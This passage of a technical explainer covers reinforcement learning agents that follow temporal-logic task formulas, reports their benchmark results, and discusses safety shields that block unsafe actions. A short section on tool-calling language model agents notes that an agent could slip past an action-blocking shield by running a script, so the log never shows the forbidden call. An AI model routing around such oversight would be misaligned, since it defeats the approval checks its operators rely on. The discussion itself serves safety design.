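Progression made the largest difference, and the graph network helped most with longer sequences. Every method did worse with more parallel sequences. The short-sighted policy was given only whether each letter would advance the task, have no effect or make the task impossible. On the tasks without prohibitions, it completed nearly all of them but took longer routes, with a discounted return of 0.40 compared with 0.47 for the graph network.

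LTL2Action can't learn the original delivery task, F(p ∧ F w) ∧ G¬s, because G¬s remains after the delivery and never progresses to true. The agent would never earn the reward of 1, and its only possible non-zero reward would be the −1 for entering the sterile room, so staying in the corridor forever would be an optimal policy. The designer has to use the weaker "until" form instead.

The network also does badly on kinds of formula it was not trained on. After Jackermeier and Abate trained it on simple sequences and avoidance tasks, its success rates on five more complicated formulas in LetterWorld ranged from 41% to 79%. Adding more complex formulas to its training made the results worse.

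### The automaton

Formulas that mean the same thing can have different syntax trees, but for tasks that end, they share the same minimal automaton. In *Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Yalcinkaya, Lauffer and colleagues (2024) encode the automaton itself with a graph neural network. They pretrain this network on "reach-avoid derived" (RAD) automata, so the method is known as RAD embeddings. The policy then learns to act on the resulting vectors.

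These are automata for finite traces, so they cannot express a patrol that never ends, but they can express some tasks that LTL cannot, such as reaching blue after visiting green an even number of times.

Jackermeier and Abate compared RAD embeddings with their own method, DeepLTL, in ZoneEnv, a simulated plane where a robot drives between coloured zones. On six tasks whose automata had four to eight states, both methods succeeded about equally often, but the robot needed more steps with RAD embeddings (on one task, 470 compared with 303 for DeepLTL). On two tasks with 15 and 19 states, RAD embeddings succeeded 65% and 66% of the time, compared with 92% and 94% for DeepLTL. The RAD results on these larger tasks varied widely between training runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

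### A path of subgoals

A planner can also choose a route through the automaton and leave only the movement to the network. GCRL-LTL, introduced in *Instructing Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Agents with Temporal Logic Objectives* (Qiu, Mao and Zhu, 2023), trains a policy to reach any single proposition. For a new formula, it searches the automaton for a sequence of propositions and pursues them one by one. Jackermeier and Abate describe it as the first of these multi-task methods to handle tasks that never end. But it is short-sighted, and it ignores prohibitions when choosing the sequence, accounting for them only while moving.

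DeepLTL gives the network the whole sequence, including what to avoid at each stage. For the delivery task F(p ∧ F w) ∧ G¬s, it starts with the four-state automaton of Start, Pharmacy visited, Done and Violated. It searches for every path that leads from the current state to an accepting state and then loops back to a state already on the path. Since the robot is never in two rooms at once, there is one such path:

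Start → Pharmacy visited → Done → Done → …

Each transition on the path becomes a reach-avoid subgoal. Its reach set contains the labels that cause the transition, and its avoid set contains the labels that lead to any other state. The remaining labels leave the automaton in its current state, so the policy can ignore them.

| Transition | Reach | Avoid | Ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start → Pharmacy visited | {p} | {s} | {w}, ∅ |
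| Pharmacy visited → Done | {w} | {s} | {p}, ∅ |
| Done → Done | {p}, {w}, ∅ | {s} | none |

The last subgoal repeats forever, so DeepLTL cuts the sequence off after a fixed number of visits to an accepting state. The sequence therefore covers only a short stretch after the delivery. When the robot reaches Done, DeepLTL forms a new sequence that again includes avoiding the sterile room.

A small network then encodes each set of labels A as

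e(A) = ρ( Σ φ(a) ),

where the sum runs over the labels a in A, φ gives each label a learned vector, and ρ is a learned function. The order of the labels makes no difference to the sum. A recurrent network processes the subgoals from last to first, so the next subgoal has the most influence on the final vector. The policy combines this vector with the robot's sensor readings and outputs a probability for each action.

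The robot heads for a pharmacy. When it arrives, the automaton moves to the state Pharmacy visited, and the first subgoal becomes "reach the ward, avoid the sterile room". The policy can learn to choose pharmacy B because its input already included the ward while the robot was looking for a pharmacy.

Some formulas allow several paths. For example, F p ∧ F w lets the robot visit the pharmacy and the ward in either order, and there is one path for each order. During training, DeepLTL also learns a value function, which estimates the discounted return from a given position for a given sequence. It follows the sequence with the highest value, so a prohibition that makes one order risky affects which sequence it chooses.

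On the "pharmacy first" path, entering the ward early leads to a different automaton state, so the ward would be in the avoid set even though visiting it early is harmless. DeepLTL keeps a label in the avoid set only if observing it would reduce the estimated value by at least a threshold (0.4 in the experiments). A higher threshold gives the policy more freedom to deviate from the path.

In each episode, the agent trains on a random sequence of subgoals instead of a formula. It earns 1 for completing the sequence and −1 for reaching anything it must currently avoid. The sequences become harder as the agent improves. In LetterWorld, the first sequences have one letter to reach and one to avoid. The last have three subgoals, each with up to two alternative letters to reach and up to three to avoid. For tasks such as "eventually stay at the docking station for good", the policy has an extra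 action for taking the automaton's jump. In ZoneEnv, the agent also prepares for these tasks by practising staying in one place.

DeepLTL discounts every step, so it may take a faster route at the cost of a slightly lower chance of success. Jackermeier and Abate chose this deliberately because speed matters in practice. They also describe a version that discounts only visits to accepting states. For that version, the average satisfaction probability of the policy with the highest return falls short of the best possible by at most

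2 log(1/γ) × O,

where O is the largest expected number of accepting visits in runs that fail, over all policies. They did not test this version, and the bound does not apply to the policies in their experiments.

### How well DeepLTL works

Jackermeier and Abate trained each method for 15 million steps and tested it on 16 unseen formulas. Besides LetterWorld and ZoneEnv, they used FlatWorld, a plane with overlapping regions where several propositions can be true at once. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the formulas in each environment.

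| Environment | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld (5 formulas) | 41–79% | 82–100% | 97–100% |
| ZoneEnv (6 formulas) | 14–93% | 85–89% | 90–98% |
| FlatWorld (5 formulas) | 7–100% | 0–82% | 86–100% |

In ZoneEnv, DeepLTL also needed 23% to 42% fewer steps than GCRL-LTL, which fits the expectation that a short-sighted method takes longer routes. Another test used a layout in which one of two permitted zones was hard to reach without touching a forbidden one. DeepLTL succeeded in 79.6% of runs, LTL2Action in 50.2% and GCRL-LTL in 9.2%. Jackermeier and Abate designed this layout to penalise plans that ignore prohibitions, so the gap would usually be smaller.

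When the task was to patrol between blue and green zones, DeepLTL completed 4.2 rounds per episode and GCRL-LTL completed 3.1. When the task was to reach blue and stay there, DeepLTL stayed for 563 steps on average and GCRL-LTL stayed for 266. The test setup may explain part of this second gap, because GCRL-LTL has no action for the automaton's jump and Jackermeier and Abate had it jump when it first entered the blue zone.

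DeepLTL coped well with longer tasks. After training on at most three subgoals, it completed 95% of tasks with six reach-avoid subgoals, compared with 62% for GCRL-LTL and 13% for LTL2Action. It also succeeded 98% of the time on a formula whose automaton has 656 states. But the size of a formula is a poor guide to its difficulty, and DeepLTL succeeded only 82% of the time on a much shorter one, which required the agent to avoid five letters until it reached a sixth and then to reach a seventh. Training had included at most three things to avoid at a time, and five letters block ten of the 49 squares.

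Performance also fell as the number of propositions in FlatWorld rose from 8 to 20. In some training runs, the policy may never learn to reach a particular region, and it then fails every task that includes that region.

### Conditions instead of lists

DeepLTL lists every label that causes a transition, and these lists grow quickly when several propositions can be true at once. With four propositions a, b, c and d, the condition "a and not c" covers four labels: {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} and {a, b, d}. DeepLTL learns a separate vector for each label, so what it learns about one does not automatically transfer to the others.

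StructLTL, the method in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, uses the condition a ∧ ¬c itself. A standard minimisation algorithm turns each list of labels into the shortest equivalent condition. The network has one vector per proposition, a learned transformation for "not", and separate learned functions for combining vectors under "and" and "or". So an agent that has learned to carry a crate and to enter region A can reuse what it learned about each for "carry a crate in region A".

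StructLTL also replaces DeepLTL's recurrent network with attention, a mechanism that weighs the later subgoals by their relevance to the current one. The weight of the i-th subgoal is proportional to

exp( q·kᵢ / √d − m(i − 1) ),

where q is a learned vector for the current subgoal, kᵢ is one for the i-th subgoal, d is their length, and m is a fixed penalty for distance. Jackermeier and Abate had earlier tried a Transformer, a larger network built around attention, in DeepLTL and found that it lowered success on all six ZoneEnv tasks. In StructLTL, only the current subgoal draws on the others, and this simpler form did better than a recurrent network.

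The experiments used ten training runs per method and two environments. One was a version of ZoneEnv in which all green zones disappear once the robot enters a purple zone. The other was a simulated warehouse where a robot carries crates and vases between regions. The table again shows the lowest and highest success rates.

| Tasks | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zones: three tasks that require planning ahead | 28–35% | 78–89% | 92–94% |
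| Warehouse: five tasks with complex combinations of conditions | 6–62% | 52–67% | 84–97% |
| Warehouse: six tasks combining three conditions, after training on at most two | not tested | 4–78% | 77–97% |

However, StructLTL succeeded less often than DeepLTL, 80% of the time versus 88%, on a warehouse task that required the robot to visit three places in order and avoid all crates and vases until it reached the first.

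A separate test measured short-sightedness. In one task, the robot had to visit a purple or red zone and then a green one, but entering purple removed the green zones, so it had to choose red. StructLTL succeeded 95% of the time, DeepLTL 77%, and GenZ-LTL, which pursues one subgoal at a time, 49%. On the most complicated task in this test, StructLTL succeeded 81% of the time and DeepLTL 47%. DeepLTL also receives the later subgoals, so including them in the input does not ensure that the policy learns to use them.

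The distance penalty m was 0.5 in the zones and 5 in the warehouse. A penalty of 5 multiplies the weight of the next subgoal by about 0.007, unless the learned scores offset this. StructLTL's advantage in the warehouse therefore probably comes mostly from the conditions rather than from planning ahead.

### Labels on the automaton's states

DeepLTL and StructLTL both build the whole automaton before the robot moves, then list the paths through it. An automaton with n states can have up to about e × n! paths without loops, where e ≈ 2.718. That is about 65 paths for four states and nearly 10 million for ten.

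SemLTL, by Abate and colleagues, avoids this by constructing each automaton state only when the robot reaches it. Each state is labeled with the remaining formula and, for recurring tasks, a second formula that tracks the current round. SemLTL computes numerical features from these formulas and gives them to the policy as input.

One feature measures how each possible observation would change a formula's "trueness". SemLTL calculates trueness by replacing every temporal part of the formula with an independent true-or-false variable and finding the share of combinations that make the resulting formula true. After the visit to the pharmacy, F w ∧ G¬s remains. Both of its temporal parts must be true, so its trueness is 1/4.

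| Next observation | Remaining formula | Trueness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward | G¬s | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| Pharmacy or corridor | F w ∧ G¬s | 0.25 | 0 |
| Sterile room | false | 0 | −0.25 |

The changes indicate that the robot should go to the ward and keep out of the sterile room. But trueness is only an approximation. The impossible task F s ∧ G¬s, "enter the sterile room and never enter it", also has a trueness of 1/4.

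Trueness measures the effect of only the next observation, so SemLTL adds a feature for pairs of propositions. For the pair (p, w), it progresses the formula as if the robot had just visited the pharmacy. It then finds all sets of propositions that would satisfy the remainder if they stayed true forever, and calculates the share of these sets that contain w. For the delivery task, the sets are {w} and {p, w}, so the score is 1. This gives the policy information about the ward before it chooses a pharmacy.

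Abate and colleagues tested this feature in a grid with two rooms that the agent enters on one-way conveyor belts. The task was to collect a parcel and then either a hammer or a wrench, and each room had only one of the two tools. The policy succeeded half the time without the feature, while training with it quickly led to the optimal policy.

The main experiment compared SemLTL with LTL2Action and DeepLTL on larger formulas. These are the results for tasks that end in LetterWorld:

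| Tasks | Average automaton states | States SemLTL built | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | SemLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small tasks from earlier work | 9 | 4.1 | 67% | 98% | 98% |
| Alternative routes, each with its own prohibitions | 233 | 5.4 | 57% | timed out | 99% |
| Alternative routes with one shared prohibition | 1,072 | 6.8 | 12% | timed out | 91% |
| A goal with eight rules of the form "if this happens, do that" | 300 | 2.8 | 74% | timed out | 100% |

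"Timed out" means that DeepLTL did not produce a single action within 600 seconds. Jackermeier and Abate's formula with 656 states did not cause this problem, which suggests that the number of paths matters more than the number of states. On the largest tasks in a harder version of ZoneEnv, SemLTL's success rate was lower, at 79%, but still above LTL2Action's 39%. On tasks that end, DeepLTL did about as well as SemLTL when it finished its search in time. On tasks that never end, SemLTL had the higher average, though its lead was usually within the variation between training runs. The gap was widest on ZoneEnv tasks that required the robot to visit five zones in order and eventually stay in a target zone for good. On these tasks, SemLTL averaged 2,503 visits to accepting states and DeepLTL averaged 914.

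SemLTL's features lose some information about order. Suppose the robot must visit the pharmacy, then the ward, then the docking station, and is never in two places at once. At the start, this task has the same features as "pharmacy, docking station, ward". The pair feature records that the ward and the docking station both matter after the pharmacy, but not which comes first. If there are two pharmacies, one next to the ward and one next to the docking station, the policy has no basis for choosing between them. The sequences in DeepLTL and StructLTL keep the order, but they require the search that SemLTL avoids. Neither 2026 paper compares SemLTL with StructLTL.

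## Keeping safety rules when the task changes

When the hospital robot receives a new errand, F(p ∧ F w) becomes F(w ∧ F p), but G¬s ("never enter the sterile room") stays the same. Whether the robot follows this rule on an errand it has never practised depends on how the designer implements it. The designer can deduct reward for breaking the rule or have the training algorithm treat it as a constraint. In both cases the robot has to learn to follow the rule, so its compliance depends on how well the training worked. The designer can also install a shield, a component that blocks or replaces actions that could break the rule, whatever policy the robot runs.

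### Penalties and thresholds

LTL2Action and DeepLTL treat safety as part of the objective. The agent earns 1 for completing its task and −1 for breaking a prohibition, so it trades safety off against speed. The short route described earlier takes 5 steps and fails one time in ten, while the safe one takes 20 steps. With a discount factor of 0.94, a usual setting in LetterWorld, the short route is worth at least 0.9 × 0.94⁵ − 0.1, or about 0.56. The safe route is worth 0.94²⁰, or about 0.29, so the agent learns to take the risk. The penalty would have to be about 3.7 to change its choice, and a building with other distances would need a different penalty.

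DeepLTL and GCRL-LTL also compare learned values with a threshold to steer the agent away from risky choices. Guo, Işik and colleagues note in *SpecRLBench* (2026) that the right threshold may vary between formulas. This makes the method poorly suited to transfer, because nobody can tune the threshold for a formula that arrives after training.

De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues use rewards differently in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (2019). Their restraining bolt, named after a science-fiction device that keeps robots in check, enforces a rule written by an authority other than the agent's designer. The rule is a formula over finite traces and can refer to features of the world that the agent does not sense. The bolt observes these features, tracks the formula's automaton and gives the agent extra reward for satisfying the formula. The agent learns from its own observations and the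 automaton's state. A robot without a detector for sterile areas could learn to stay out of them this way if it can connect the bolt's signals to something it does sense, such as its position.

The hospital could fit the same bolt to another robot, or keep it when the errand changes. But the bolt works only through reward, so each robot has to learn to follow the rule and will usually break it while learning. A large enough reward for the errand can also outweigh the reward from the bolt.

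### GenZ-LTL: one subgoal at a time

GenZ-LTL, the method in *One Subgoal at a Time*, separates the safety rule from the reward. Like DeepLTL, it searches the formula's automaton for successful paths and turns their transitions into reach-avoid subgoals. But its avoid set contains only labels that lead to a state outside all of these paths.

If the robot may visit the pharmacy and the ward in either order, it starts with two candidate subgoals, one for each room. The avoid set for both subgoals contains only the sterile room, because the robot can still succeed after visiting either room first. Entering anything in the avoid set makes the formula impossible to satisfy, so GenZ-LTL treats avoidance as a hard constraint.

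DeepLTL's policy receives the whole sequence of subgoals, while GenZ-LTL's receives only the current one. The researchers give two main reasons for using only the current subgoal. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length, so an agent can practise only a small share of them and may do badly on sequences longer than those it trained on. The agent also may be unable to see the places that later subgoals refer to. When the researchers restricted the agent's view to half of the environment, GenZ-LTL had a higher success rate and a lower violation rate than DeepLTL.

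This keeps training simple because the algorithm never needs to sample a whole formula. It draws a random subgoal, draws another whenever the agent completes one, and ends the episode when a violation occurs or time runs out.

The drawback is short-sightedness, which hurt GenZ-LTL's performance in the StructLTL tests. It can also affect safety when a prohibition begins partway through a task. Suppose the robot may cross the visitors' area until it picks up the medicine but not afterwards, and one of two pharmacies opens only onto that area. A policy given only "reach a pharmacy" may enter that one, and it then cannot leave without breaking the rule. G¬s is less prone to this problem because the sterile room is in the avoid set at every stage.

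### Simplifying what the agent observes

A direct encoding of a subgoal and its avoid set takes |AP| + 2^|AP| bits, where |AP| is the number of propositions. LetterWorld has 12 letters, so it needs 4,108 bits. GenZ-LTL can often do without this encoding, because for a single subgoal the agent only needs to know whether to reach, avoid or ignore each place.

In ZoneEnv, the robot has a separate set of distance readings for each colour. For "reach blue, avoid green and yellow", GenZ-LTL gives the policy the blue readings as "distance to the target". For each direction, it also gives the policy the smaller of the green and yellow readings as "distance to danger". The policy's inputs therefore have the same form whatever the colours are.

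The agent can therefore follow formulas about colours absent from its training, which the other methods cannot do. With 4 to 10 colours, it completed 91% to 96% of its runs and broke a rule in 2% to 3%. The method works only if the robot senses every proposition in the same way, so it would not handle a new rule about the robot's speed. The researchers describe such cases as an open challenge.

### How the constraint works

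At each step, the environment returns a safety signal h, which is 1 if the current label is in the avoid set and −1 otherwise. The safety value of a state x under a policy is the highest signal on the run that follows:

V_h(x) = max over t of h(x_t).

It is 1 if the run ever enters the avoid set and −1 if it never does. Wherever some policy can keep V_h(x) at or below 0, the chosen policy should have the highest expected return V_r(x) among those that do. From states where a violation is inevitable, the policy should make V_h as low as possible.

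The algorithm does not know beforehand which states allow a safe run. It therefore trains a further network to produce a weight λ(x) for each state, and adjusts the policy to increase, roughly,

V_r(x) − λ(x) V_h(x).

The weight rises in states where the policy breaks the constraint and falls where it complies. In the route example, it could rise until the short route is no longer worth taking, whereas a fixed penalty stays at 1 everywhere. GenZ-LTL uses the same expression to choose between candidate subgoals, so it can select a distant pharmacy if the way to the near one is dangerous.

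The constraint is "hard" in its definition, but the agent learns to meet it only approximately, because a neural network trained on sampled runs estimates averages. If 10% of the runs from some state enter the avoid set, the average of their safety values is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.8. This is below 0, so the trained constraint can count as met in that state even though one run in ten breaks the rule. The method doesn't guarantee a particular violation rate, so the evidence for its safety has to come from experiments.

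### When a subgoal is out of reach

The automaton may contain paths that are impossible in the environment. One test formula, ¬yellow U ((blue ∧ green) ∨ magenta), requires the robot to avoid yellow until it reaches either an overlap of blue and green or a magenta zone. In the layouts used for this test, blue and green never overlap but are closer to the robot than magenta. The learned values usually favour the overlap, and policies that cannot switch to another path get stuck trying to reach it.

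GenZ-LTL sets a time limit of

(1 + ε) × μ,

where μ is the largest number of steps that the trained agent needed for any subgoal in training and ε adds a margin. If the time runs out, the algorithm marks the subgoal as unreachable and switches to the best remaining one. The robot should still be able to complete the task after switching, because it has respected the avoid set in the meantime. If no subgoal remains, the algorithm reports failure, although another order of subgoals might have worked.

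A timeout doesn't prove that a subgoal is unreachable. In a hospital much larger than the training environment, reaching the ward could take longer than the time limit, and the robot would give up on a task it could have completed.

### How often the robot breaks the rules

GenZ-LTL succeeded in 93% to 100% of runs on each of 16 formulas for tasks that end, and broke a rule in at most 2%. For endless tasks, the researchers made the runs ten times as long as in training. When the robot had to patrol between blue and green zones without touching yellow or magenta, GenZ-LTL violated the formula in 7% of runs, compared with 39% for DeepLTL.

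These runs lasted 10,000 steps. If the risk per step stayed the same, a run ten times as long would break the rule with probability 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%, and an endless run would almost certainly break it. G¬s applies forever, so a low violation rate in a test of fixed length does not imply a high probability of satisfying the formula. A hospital that keeps its robot in service for years would need to know the violation rate per hour of operation.

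Guo and colleagues then built SpecRLBench to compare methods more broadly. It includes LetterWorld, ZoneEnv and a robot arm that must reach some regions and avoid others. There are 19 variants in total, which differ in the robot's body, its sensors and whether the zones move. All five methods had policy networks of the same size and trained for 15 million steps. The table gives the success rate and, after the slash, the violation rate on tasks that end. "Familiar" formulas come from the same distribution as the training formulas, while "unfamiliar" ones have more stages.

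| Environment and formulas | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | RAD embeddings | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, familiar | 59 / 13% | 76 / 7% | 91 / 8% | 83 / 3% | 98 / 0% |
| Letters, unfamiliar | 1 / 23% | 66 / 10% | 79 / 11% | 70 / 3% | 94 / 0% |
| Zones, familiar | 58 / 21% | 85 / 9% | 92 / 6% | 84 / 9% | 98 / 1% |
| Zones, unfamiliar | 4 / 40% | 63 / 11% | 69 / 15% | 71 / 13% | 96 / 1% |
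| Arm, familiar | 37 / 13% | 90 / 10% | 96 / 1% | 98 / 1% | 100 / 0% |
| Arm, unfamiliar | 0 / 53% | 82 / 17% | 75 / 2% | 95 / 2% | 100 / 0% |

As with LTL-Transfer, a low violation rate means little without the success rate. In a four-legged robot test from *One Subgoal at a Time*, DeepLTL had both a 0% violation rate and a 0% success rate on three formulas.

On endless tasks, the violation rates of DeepLTL and GCRL-LTL rose sharply in the letters and zones environments. These tasks include patrols, tasks in which visiting one place requires the agent to then visit another, and (except in the letters environment) tasks that require the agent to stay in one place permanently.

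| Environment | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 47–56% | 21–37% | 1–3% |
| Zones | 23–46% | 17–34% | 4–5% |
| Arm | 18–25% | 3–6% | 0–1% |

The same four researchers developed GenZ-LTL and SpecRLBench, and some of their choices favour GenZ-LTL. It trains on single reach-avoid subgoals, and each stage of an unfamiliar formula is still one of these, so the longer formulas are much less new to it than to methods that take in a whole formula or sequence. Few of the benchmark's tasks penalise short-sighted choices the way the StructLTL tests did. Results also depend on how a policy picks its actions. In their earlier comparison, the researchers had every policy take its most probable action instead of sampling one. DeepLTL's success rate there averaged 87% on four LetterWorld formulas from its original tests, in which Jackermeier and Abate had sampled the actions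 and reported at least 97%. Sampling raised DeepLTL's success rate in the new comparison too, but it also raised its violation rate.

These choices are unlikely to explain the whole gap in safety. The gap is large, with violation rates of 4% or 5% against 17% to 34%, and it appears in several environments and for several kinds of formula. The ablation in *One Subgoal at a Time* also suggests that the constraint is part of the reason. GenZ-LTL without its simplified observations was still safer than DeepLTL in a layout where the forbidden zone lay between the robot and its target.

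Every method succeeded less often and broke the rules more often when Guo and colleagues used robots that are harder to control, replaced distance readings with camera images or let the zones move. They also applied policies trained for one robot, without further training, to several robots with a joint formula. On endless tasks, GenZ-LTL then broke the rules in 6% to 8% of runs and DeepLTL in 17% to 48%. These figures do not count collisions between robots, which a hospital would want to prohibit.

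### A shield as a game

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) use a separate shield to enforce the safety formula, leaving the learning algorithm free to optimise its reward. The shield needs a safety automaton for the formula and an abstraction of the environment. The abstraction is a coarse, finite-state model of what can happen after each action, without probabilities.

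The running example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The agent has to learn how to save energy, because nobody knows exactly how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

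The algorithm treats this as a game between the shield and the environment. A state of the game pairs a state of the safety automaton with a state of the abstraction. The environment picks any observation that the abstraction allows, and the shield picks an action. The shield wins if the safety automaton never reaches a violation. To solve the game, the algorithm

1. starts with all the states in which the rule is still intact;
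2. removes every state in which the environment can force the game out of this set, whatever the shield does;
3. repeats the second step until nothing changes.

The remaining states form the winning region. In each of them, the shield allows an action only if it is certain to lead to another state in the region.

The game for the tank has 602 states. The resulting shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres if nothing flows out, so opening it at 94 could fill the tank. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because closing it at 3 could empty the tank. Between these limits, the agent can take any action that follows the rule about the valve.

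Unlike a monitor, which can only report that the tank has overflowed, a shield plans ahead. It must act while a safe action still exists, just as a driver heading for a cliff must brake long before the edge.

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose an action and replaces it only if it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that either kind keeps the safety formula true during and after training, as long as the abstraction is correct. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, in that it blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the abstraction.

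### One shield for many errands

This construction doesn't use the reward, so the hospital can compute a shield for G¬s once and the robot can use it for "pharmacy, then ward", "ward, then pharmacy" and any later errand in the same building. A post-posed shield also works with a trained policy, so the hospital could add it to DeepLTL or GenZ-LTL without retraining them. Whether the robot follows the rule then no longer depends on how well the policy performs on a new formula.

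The shield enforces only the safety part of the formula, so it may stop the robot from completing an errand. Suppose the policy tries to cut through the sterile room on the way to the ward. If the shield replaces this step with "wait" and the policy keeps choosing the same step, the robot will stand in the corridor forever, satisfying G¬s but never F w. The shield also doesn't take probabilities into account. If the floor is slippery and the only corridor to the ward runs past an open door to the sterile room, the shield blocks that corridor however unlikely a slip is, and the robot cannot reach the ward.

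Training behind a shield also affects the policy. After a post-posed shield replaces an unsafe action, the algorithm can either punish the agent for proposing it or give the proposal the reward that the replacement earned. An agent rewarded this way has no reason to avoid unsafe proposals, which may become part of its optimal policy. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that even punishing the agent doesn't guarantee that it will stop making them, so the shield has to stay in place after training. If a hospital copied such a policy to another robot without the shield, that robot could enter the sterile room.

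### When the rule changes

Some safety rules depend on the robot's errand rather than on the building. The robot must avoid a corridor with a wet floor one day and a quarantined ward the next. A new rule normally requires a new shield. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case where the designer knows in advance which rules might apply, but not which of them will apply together.

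Each rule has the form G g, "stay within the safe set g". Ten rules give 1,024 combinations, and each added rule doubles that number, so preparing a shield for every combination becomes impractical as the list grows. Computing a shield only when a combination comes up could leave the robot unprotected during the computation. The method instead computes one shield per rule in advance and combines them when needed. It first allows only the actions that all the relevant shields allow, and then removes dead ends.

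A dead end arises when the shields for two rules each permit an action but have none in common. Suppose the robot enters a one-way passage that forks, with the sterile room on the left and the quarantined ward on the right. The shield for the sterile room allows only a right turn and the shield for the ward allows only a left turn, so together they allow nothing. The algorithm removes the fork from the permitted states, then any state from which the robot might be unable to avoid the fork, and so on back to the entrance of the passage. Corsi and colleagues prove that the combined shield is as permissive as one computed from scratch for both rules.

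In simulated tests, a robot discovered obstacles as it moved through unknown terrain. Preparing the shields took a few minutes, and adapting them took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step. Recomputing the shield each time took up to five times as long as adapting it. The robot never hit an obstacle, which the shield's construction guarantees if the model is correct. A delay of a few seconds may be acceptable for a slow delivery robot but not for a car.

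Switching shields can also be unsafe, because the robot may already be in a state where the new shield cannot protect it, such as moving too fast to stop before an obstacle that has just come into view. For stationary obstacles, Corsi and colleagues solve this by treating everything outside the robot's view as forbidden. The robot keeps its current shield, which confines it to the area it can see, until a new shield covers its present state. They prove that the robot stays safe and always has at least one permitted action. The method makes the robot cautious, because it must always be able to stay within the area it has already seen.

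The dynamics model stays the same, and the rules must come from the prepared list. For continuous movement, the method divides the space into a grid and assumes the worst case within each cell, so it may block actions that are safe.

### When the dynamics change

A shield is only as reliable as its abstraction of the environment. If the owner of the water tank installs a pump that delivers 3 litres per second, the old shield will still open the valve at 93 litres, and the tank may receive 9 more litres within three seconds and overflow. The shield can fail because its abstraction describes the old pump, even though the safety formula has not changed and the calculation was correct.

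The shield also stops protecting the system once the system observes behaviour that the abstraction rules out. The shield only has to work in environments that match the model, so the game counts any such behaviour as a win for the shield. Every continuation then counts as a win too, and the shield as defined allows every action from then on. A designer can avoid this by treating a mismatch between the model and the environment as an emergency, for instance by stopping the robot if stopping is safe.

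The designer could also start with a more cautious abstraction, such as one that allows for any inflow up to 3 litres per second. The shield would then still work after the pump changes, but it would block more actions from the beginning. If the abstraction allows for too many behaviours, the winning region may be empty, in which case there is no shield. Corsi and colleagues list several other shields that update their model of the environment as the agent discovers how it behaves. Until that model is correct, however, these shields may permit an unsafe action.

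G¬s can therefore be reused unchanged in another hospital, but its shield has to be rebuilt. The new building has different doors, floors and corridors, so the designer has to make a new abstraction and solve the game again. A learned policy doesn't need this abstraction, but its violation rate also depends on the environments where it was trained and tested.

### Agents that call software tools

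A post-posed shield needs no access to a policy's internals, so the same idea can apply to a large language model agent that acts by calling software tools. Suppose the agent must not send a report before a manager has approved it. An automaton can read the log of tool calls, and a program between the agent and its tools can block "send" until "approve" appears in the log.

A rule that forbids an action is simpler to enforce than one that keeps a robot out of a room, because the shield can refuse the action without predicting its effects. For a rule about consequences, such as "never leave the database without a backup", the shield needs an abstraction that identifies which commands can delete or corrupt the backup. A cautious abstraction would block most commands that change files, but loosening it might let through a command that damages the backup.

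The agent may also have several ways to produce the same effect. If it writes a script that sends the report, the log may record only that the agent ran a program. The automaton then never reads "send", so the shield does not block the action.

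## Connecting propositions to the world

Every method so far, including the shield, relies on a labelling function that marks the sterile room correctly. In a simulator the designer can write one directly, because the program stores the position of every object. Transfer makes labelling harder. The formula G¬s stays the same in a second hospital, but the sterile room there may have a glass door, which a detector trained on pictures of steel doors may miss. The second hospital may also have no pharmacy, only a cabinet that dispenses medicine. Someone then has to decide whether a visit to the cabinet makes p true, because the formula does not define p.

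### Propositions with parameters

A policy with a fixed list of propositions has no vector for "radiology" if it trained only on "pharmacy" and "ward". *PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list with predicates, which are statements with blanks for numbers. For a robot arm, pos(x, y, z) is true when the gripper is at the given point, and has(r, g, b) is true when it holds a cube of the given colour. Filling in the numbers turns a predicate into an ordinary proposition, so the formulas are still LTL.

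For each predicate, a small network converts the numbers into a vector. This vector replaces the one that an existing method (StructLTL in the main experiments) would have looked up in its list. The agent can then use what it learns about one point to help with nearby points. An alternative is to divide each number's range into bins and treat each combination of bins as a separate proposition. With ten bins per axis, a point in three-dimensional space would require 1,000 propositions, and the agent would have to learn each from scratch.

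The tests used four simulated environments. A four-legged robot walked between zones of arbitrary colours, two drones flew to points in space, an arm moved cubes, and an agent crossed a grid with a radiation field. In the coloured zones, the new vectors alone gave success rates of 95% to 100% on finite tasks, and in the grid they gave 86% to 100%, generally well above the alternatives. With the arm, the success rate stayed near zero because an untrained arm almost never picks up the right cube and brings it to the right place by chance.

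Cloete and colleagues therefore add a second component, which changes the reward at each step by

γΦ(x′) − Φ(x).

Here Φ increases as the robot gets closer to its current subgoal and farther from what it must avoid. Over a whole episode these additions cancel out, except for a term that depends only on the starting state, so the best policy stays the same. The arm's success rates rose to between 76% and 97%.

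The designer must still supply the predicates and a program that decides whether each predicate is true for any given numbers. The extra reward also needs a rough measure of closeness, and the designer must mark which conditions persist (for example, a held cube stays in the gripper while the arm moves). Cloete and colleagues leave uncertain and learned labelling functions to future work. A designer with a predicate for positions could forbid a room that never came up in training by giving its coordinates. But the formula would have to change for each building, and someone would still need to know which room is sterile.

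### Learning the labels from rewards

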